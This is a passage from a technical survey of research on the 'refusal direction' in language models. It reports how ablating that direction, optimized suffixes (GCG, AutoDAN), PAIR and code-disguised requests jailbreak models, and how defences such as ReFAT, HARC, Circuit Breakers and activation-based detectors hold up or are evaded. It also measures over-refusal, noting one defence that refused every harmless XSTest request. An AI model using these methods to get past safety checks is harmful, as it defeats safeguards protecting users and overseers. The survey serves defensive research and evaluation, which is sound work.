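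Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, examined the role of the chain of thought in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and subtracted a refusal direction computed at the end of the user's instruction:

| Refusal direction subtracted | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
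| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written while the direction was subtracted | 94% |
| No | Written while the direction was subtracted | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, the model complied with only 39% of requests under the intervention. Removing the reasoning raised compliance to 70%, so the reasoning was helping to maintain the refusal. The last row shows the reverse effect. Reasoning written under the intervention led the model to comply with 48% of requests even after the intervention ended.

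The researchers conclude that activations and the chain of thought encode refusal jointly. However, subtracting a single direction throughout the reasoning and the answer produced 94% compliance, so one direction was nearly enough to suppress refusal when the subtraction began with the reasoning. These figures come from one model, and the researchers did not test whether particular statements in its reasoning caused the refusals.

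A chain of thought also makes it harder for a loss on the prompt's activations to succeed, because the model has more text in which to return to a refusal. To penalize that, the search would have to include activations from the chain of thought, which may change with every candidate suffix, so the model would have to generate it again each time.

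## What defences built on the refusal direction reveal

If different jailbreaks all work by suppressing the same internal signal, a model that learns to refuse without that signal should resist attacks it never saw in training. Defences can therefore help test whether suppressing the signal causes jailbreaks to succeed, which correlations between activations and success cannot establish. Attacks that still break the trained model probably work in another way. If training that doesn't involve the signal protects the model just as well, the first defence's success is weaker evidence that the attacks share a mechanism.

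### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, using a method they call ReFAT. Adversarial training normally means attacking a model throughout its training and teaching it to respond safely. This takes a lot of compute when each attack requires a long search for a suffix, so ReFAT edits the model's activations instead.

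The researchers first checked whether the edit resembles real attacks. They attacked 400 HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using GCG, AutoDAN, a set of handwritten templates, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. For the prompts that succeeded, they computed

attack shift = mean activation with the attack − mean activation for the same requests alone

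At all but the earliest layers, this shift pointed largely opposite to the refusal direction, far more than chance would explain. But the analysis excluded the failed prompts, which may have shifted the same way.

They then held the refusal component at its average value for plain harmful requests while the models answered the successful attack prompts. Nearly all the attacks stopped working. This is only limited evidence that the attacks had worked by suppressing the refusal component. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so a large refusal component might stop any jailbreak, however it works. Yu and colleagues report almost unchanged benchmark scores under the same intervention, which suggests the models were not simply refusing everything, although their appendix labels the intervention as ablation.

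ReFAT itself has three parts:

1. Every few training steps, it computes a new refusal direction at each layer from small samples of harmful and harmless requests.
2. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and about half the time it removes the refusal direction from their activations first.
3. It trains the model to answer harmless requests, with the activations left alone.

In effect, the loss is

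−½ log p(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − ½ log p(refusal | harmful request) − log p(helpful answer | harmless request)

After training, the model runs without any edits. Because ReFAT keeps recomputing the directions during training, moving the refusal signal elsewhere doesn't avoid the edit. The model has to use evidence of harm that remains after the average difference between harmful and harmless requests is removed. The earlier example with harmful requests at (4, 0) and (0, 4) shows one way this can work, since each request keeps a coordinate above the threshold after ablation. Yu and colleagues don't report whether the trained models arrange their activations like this.

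### How well ReFAT protects

The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the input's token vectors. The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates, averaged over three judges. The last column is the share of harmless but harmful-sounding XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Direction ablated | XSTest answered |
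|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
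| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.75% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

Refusal training is the most informative control because it differs from ReFAT only in leaving the refusal direction in place during training. It barely reduced GCG's success, while ReFAT cut it by half or more without training on any adversarial suffixes. This supports the view that GCG suffixes and ablation of the refusal direction work through a shared mechanism.

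CAT protects against GCG about as well as ReFAT does, but ablating the refusal direction still jailbreaks CAT models. A model can therefore resist suffixes while its refusal still depends on the direction. CAT may make the direction harder to suppress through the input, whereas ReFAT makes the model less reliant on it. Against handwritten templates on Gemma, removing the direction during training added nothing, since refusal training and ReFAT each reduced attack success from 26.2% to 9.9%.

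ReFAT did little damage to the models' other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by at most 0.7 points, and no model refused more than six of the test's 5,700 questions. R2D2, a defence that runs GCG during training, needs about 1,000 times as many forward and backward passes as ReFAT.

Some GCG suffixes still broke the ReFAT-trained Llama by getting it to answer in Italian or colloquial English, which suggests a gap in how ReFAT measures refusal. Yu and colleagues note that the harmless instructions they used to compute the refusal directions contain little language of this kind, and they recommend using more varied ones.

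### Attacks that suppress harmfulness instead

Later work casts doubt on the idea that all attacks share a single mechanism. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, measuring the separate harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues had described. Persona prompts lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, while PAIR did the reverse. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, lowered both.

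The result for PAIR may be consistent with Yu and colleagues' seemingly contradictory finding that it pushes activations against the refusal direction. They measured at the last token of the user's turn. If that token comes before the chat-format tokens, it should mainly represent harmfulness on Zhao and colleagues' account, and both studies would then indicate that PAIR makes requests look less harmful to the model. The choice of layer also matters. Chua and colleagues show their main results at layer 27 of Llama's 32, where the two directions are most distinct, while Arditi and colleagues excluded layers that late because they may affect only the wording of the output.

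Chua and colleagues built their defence, HARC, to activate both signals on every harmful request. For a harmful request, the main part of its loss is

max(0, m − cos(h₁, v_harm)) + max(0, m − cos(h₂, v_refusal))

where h₁ is the activation at the end of the request, h₂ is the one at the format tokens just before the answer, and m is a minimum cosine. If m is 0.5 and the cosines are 0.7 and 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4. For harmless requests, the loss penalizes any positive cosine. HARC applies similar terms to the first 32 tokens of the response, because the researchers found that the harmfulness signal often returns once the model is writing harmful text.

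These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary refusal training on the same data for comparison:

| Test | Original | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| XSTest requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Refusal training alone stopped most attempts using the first two attacks, so HARC's clearest advantage is that it refuses fewer harmless requests. Even that advantage may not come from the two directions, because HARC also penalizes changes to the model's output on harmless requests and the refusal-training baseline does not.

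CodeAttack remained effective. Chua and colleagues say this is because its activations are nearly at right angles to both directions, which they say leaves the loss almost no gradient. But the gradient of the cosine with respect to an activation vector h has size √(1 − cos²) / |h|, which for a given |h| is largest at a right angle. A simpler explanation is that the training data apparently contained no requests disguised as code. Either way, the failure shows that strengthening these two signals doesn't protect against an attack that activates neither.

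The researchers did not test suffix attacks or attacks designed against HARC. They found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undoes the defence.

### Circuit Breakers and a transferred suffix

Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defence by Andy Zou and colleagues, instead reroutes harmful representations to an orthogonal space, according to Chua and colleagues' summary. If the original activation for some harmful content was (3, 4), the retrained model might compute (4, −3), whose dot product with the original is 12 − 12 = 0. If this worked perfectly, suppressing refusal wouldn't help an attacker, because later layers would no longer receive the representations needed to produce a harmful answer.

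Huang and colleagues used AutoDAN's search and the IRIS loss to optimize a suffix on the undefended Llama-3, then tried it on the version with Circuit Breakers. It worked on 25% of HarmBench requests, compared with 2.5% for white-box GCG, which attacks the defended model directly. Trying all 50 of their suffixes on each request raised the rate to 65%.

The gap between 25% and 2.5% doesn't measure the value of suppressing refusal. Huang and colleagues copied the GCG figure from the Circuit Breakers paper, and their own attack also differs in its search method, its handwritten starting text and its choice of the best suffix from 50. They ran better-matched comparisons on 50 new AdvBench requests:

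| Attack | Llama-3 with Circuit Breakers | Mistral with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, target string | 34% | 70% |
| AutoDAN, probe (SCAV) | 10% | 66% |
| AutoDAN, IRIS | 46% | 56% |
| GCG, IRIS | 74% | 90% |

With AutoDAN's search, IRIS did better than the target string on Llama-3 and worse on Mistral. Each difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so neither is clear. GCG did much better with IRIS than AutoDAN did, but the researchers give no result here for GCG with its usual loss.

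The AdvBench rates are much higher than the 25% on HarmBench partly because the highest ones come from a different attack. The suffix used on HarmBench came from AutoDAN's search and had a 46% success rate on AdvBench against the same model, so the drop for the same attack is 21 percentage points. Huang and colleagues had optimized and selected this suffix on AdvBench requests, which gave it an advantage there. They also switched from Llama Guard 2 to HarmBench's judge, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because HarmBench's judge gave higher success rates on most of the commercial models they tested.

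In their most revealing test, which used no suffix, they took the refusal direction from the undefended Llama-3 and ablated it in the defended model, which then gave harmful answers to 94% of 50 AdvBench requests. The defended model therefore still relied on that direction, and its rerouting did not stop harmful answers once the direction was removed.

Attacks other than refusal suppression also defeat Circuit Breakers. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites an attack by Schwinn and Geisler that directly changes the input's token vectors and succeeded on 100% of requests to both released models. The defence's effectiveness also varies by model. In Chua and colleagues' tests with fixed attacks, it lowered average attack success from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-7B.

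### Making disguised requests look plain

A defence can also avoid specifying what refusal looks like. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained reasoning models to process a disguised harmful request as if it were the plain one. They minimized

sum over l and t of |h(l, t; disguised request) − h₀(l, t; plain request)|²

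where h₀ is the original model's activation. The sum covers every layer l and the last few tokens t that both prompts share, which are usually about six format tokens before the reasoning begins. This is much like the loss that Akar used to match a steering vector, except that Akar searched for text and this method changes the model's weights. It relies on the original model refusing the plain request.

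For comparison, they trained the same models to reproduce the original model's reasoning and answer to the plain request (output consistency). They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model by reinforcement learning, and counted a request as broken if any of 40 attempts worked:

| Model | No defence | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
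| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |

Activation consistency did at least as well on every model, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output consistency. The attacker may also have been too weak to find the defences' limits. On Qwen3-1.7B with output consistency, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts succeeded on 51% of requests, a higher rate than the trained attacker's with 40 attempts per request. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-based white-box attacks.

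The defence also held when the model's chain of thought was replaced with one that had led the original model to comply. All five models still refused at least 98% of the time, as measured by a check for refusal phrases. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form before the reasoning starts and to persist even when the reasoning supports complying.

The training does not explicitly use a refusal direction, but it produced something similar. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations. On Qwen3-8B, adding this vector to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model removed most of the protection. With the vector added at the strongest setting, the original model also refused about 21% of harmless requests. The effect was only partial on three of the other four models. A defence that works through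 one direction may have the same weakness as ordinary refusal, but these tests don't show whether input text could exploit it.

### Detecting unusual refusal patterns

A detector leaves the model unchanged and flags suspicious inputs. Derya and Sunar's detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then computes how far these numbers are from those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

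distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the list of cosines, μ is their average over ordinary prompts and Σ records how they vary together. Suppose the cosines at two layers each average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and have a correlation of 0.9. A prompt at (0.6, 0.6) has a distance of 1.0, while one at (0.6, 0.4) has a distance of 4.5. Each value is equally ordinary by itself, but the second combination is rare because the two layers normally agree.

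Attackers who know how an activation-based detector works can sometimes find inputs that evade it, as Derya and Sunar showed for JBShield, an earlier detector. RTV had an AUC of 0.99 against the same attack. The best attack designed for RTV itself succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, because attacks are rare among real requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and a detector catches 95% of attacks while flagging 2% of other requests, only about one flagged request in 22 is an attack.

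RTV works because suffixes produce activations that resemble neither those of harmless requests nor those of ordinary harmful ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, found a similar pattern in models that also take images, where jailbroken requests formed a separate group from both harmless and refused ones. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding, because an attack can move activations against the refusal direction without moving them to where those of harmless requests are.

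### Choosing attacks for a fair test

Attacks on the refusal direction are a good test of defences such as CAT and Circuit Breakers because they can expose weaknesses that standard attacks miss. Llama-3 with CAT looks well protected when tested only with GCG, but ablating the refusal direction raises the attack success rate from 11.8% to 36.5%. Circuit Breakers also looked strong until Huang and colleagues removed the refusal direction.

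Ablating the refusal direction is a poorer test of a defence that was trained against it. In the original Llama-3 and Mistral, ablation was the strongest attack that Yu and colleagues tried. After ReFAT, GCG succeeded more often than ablation on Llama-3 (13.3% against 10.4%), and AutoDAN did on Mistral (28.5% against 21.1%), so treating ablation as the worst case would have underestimated the remaining risk. A low success rate for a representation attack is therefore much weaker evidence that a defence works if the defence was trained on the same direction, though a high rate is always evidence against it.

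A credible evaluation should run GCG with its usual target on the defended model, for long enough to break the undefended model. It should then repeat the search with a representation objective and also ablate the direction, recomputing it in the defended model each time. It should include attacks that may not depend on the direction, such as requests disguised as code or written in other languages, and prefilled answers or reasoning. To cover attackers without access to the weights, it should test suffixes transferred from undefended models and an attacker model trained against the defence. If the developer plans to release the weights, the evaluation should include fine-tuning on harmful examples.

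An evaluation of a defence also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. In Chua and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a defence called RepBend had the lowest average attack success rate, 1.9%, but refused every XSTest request.
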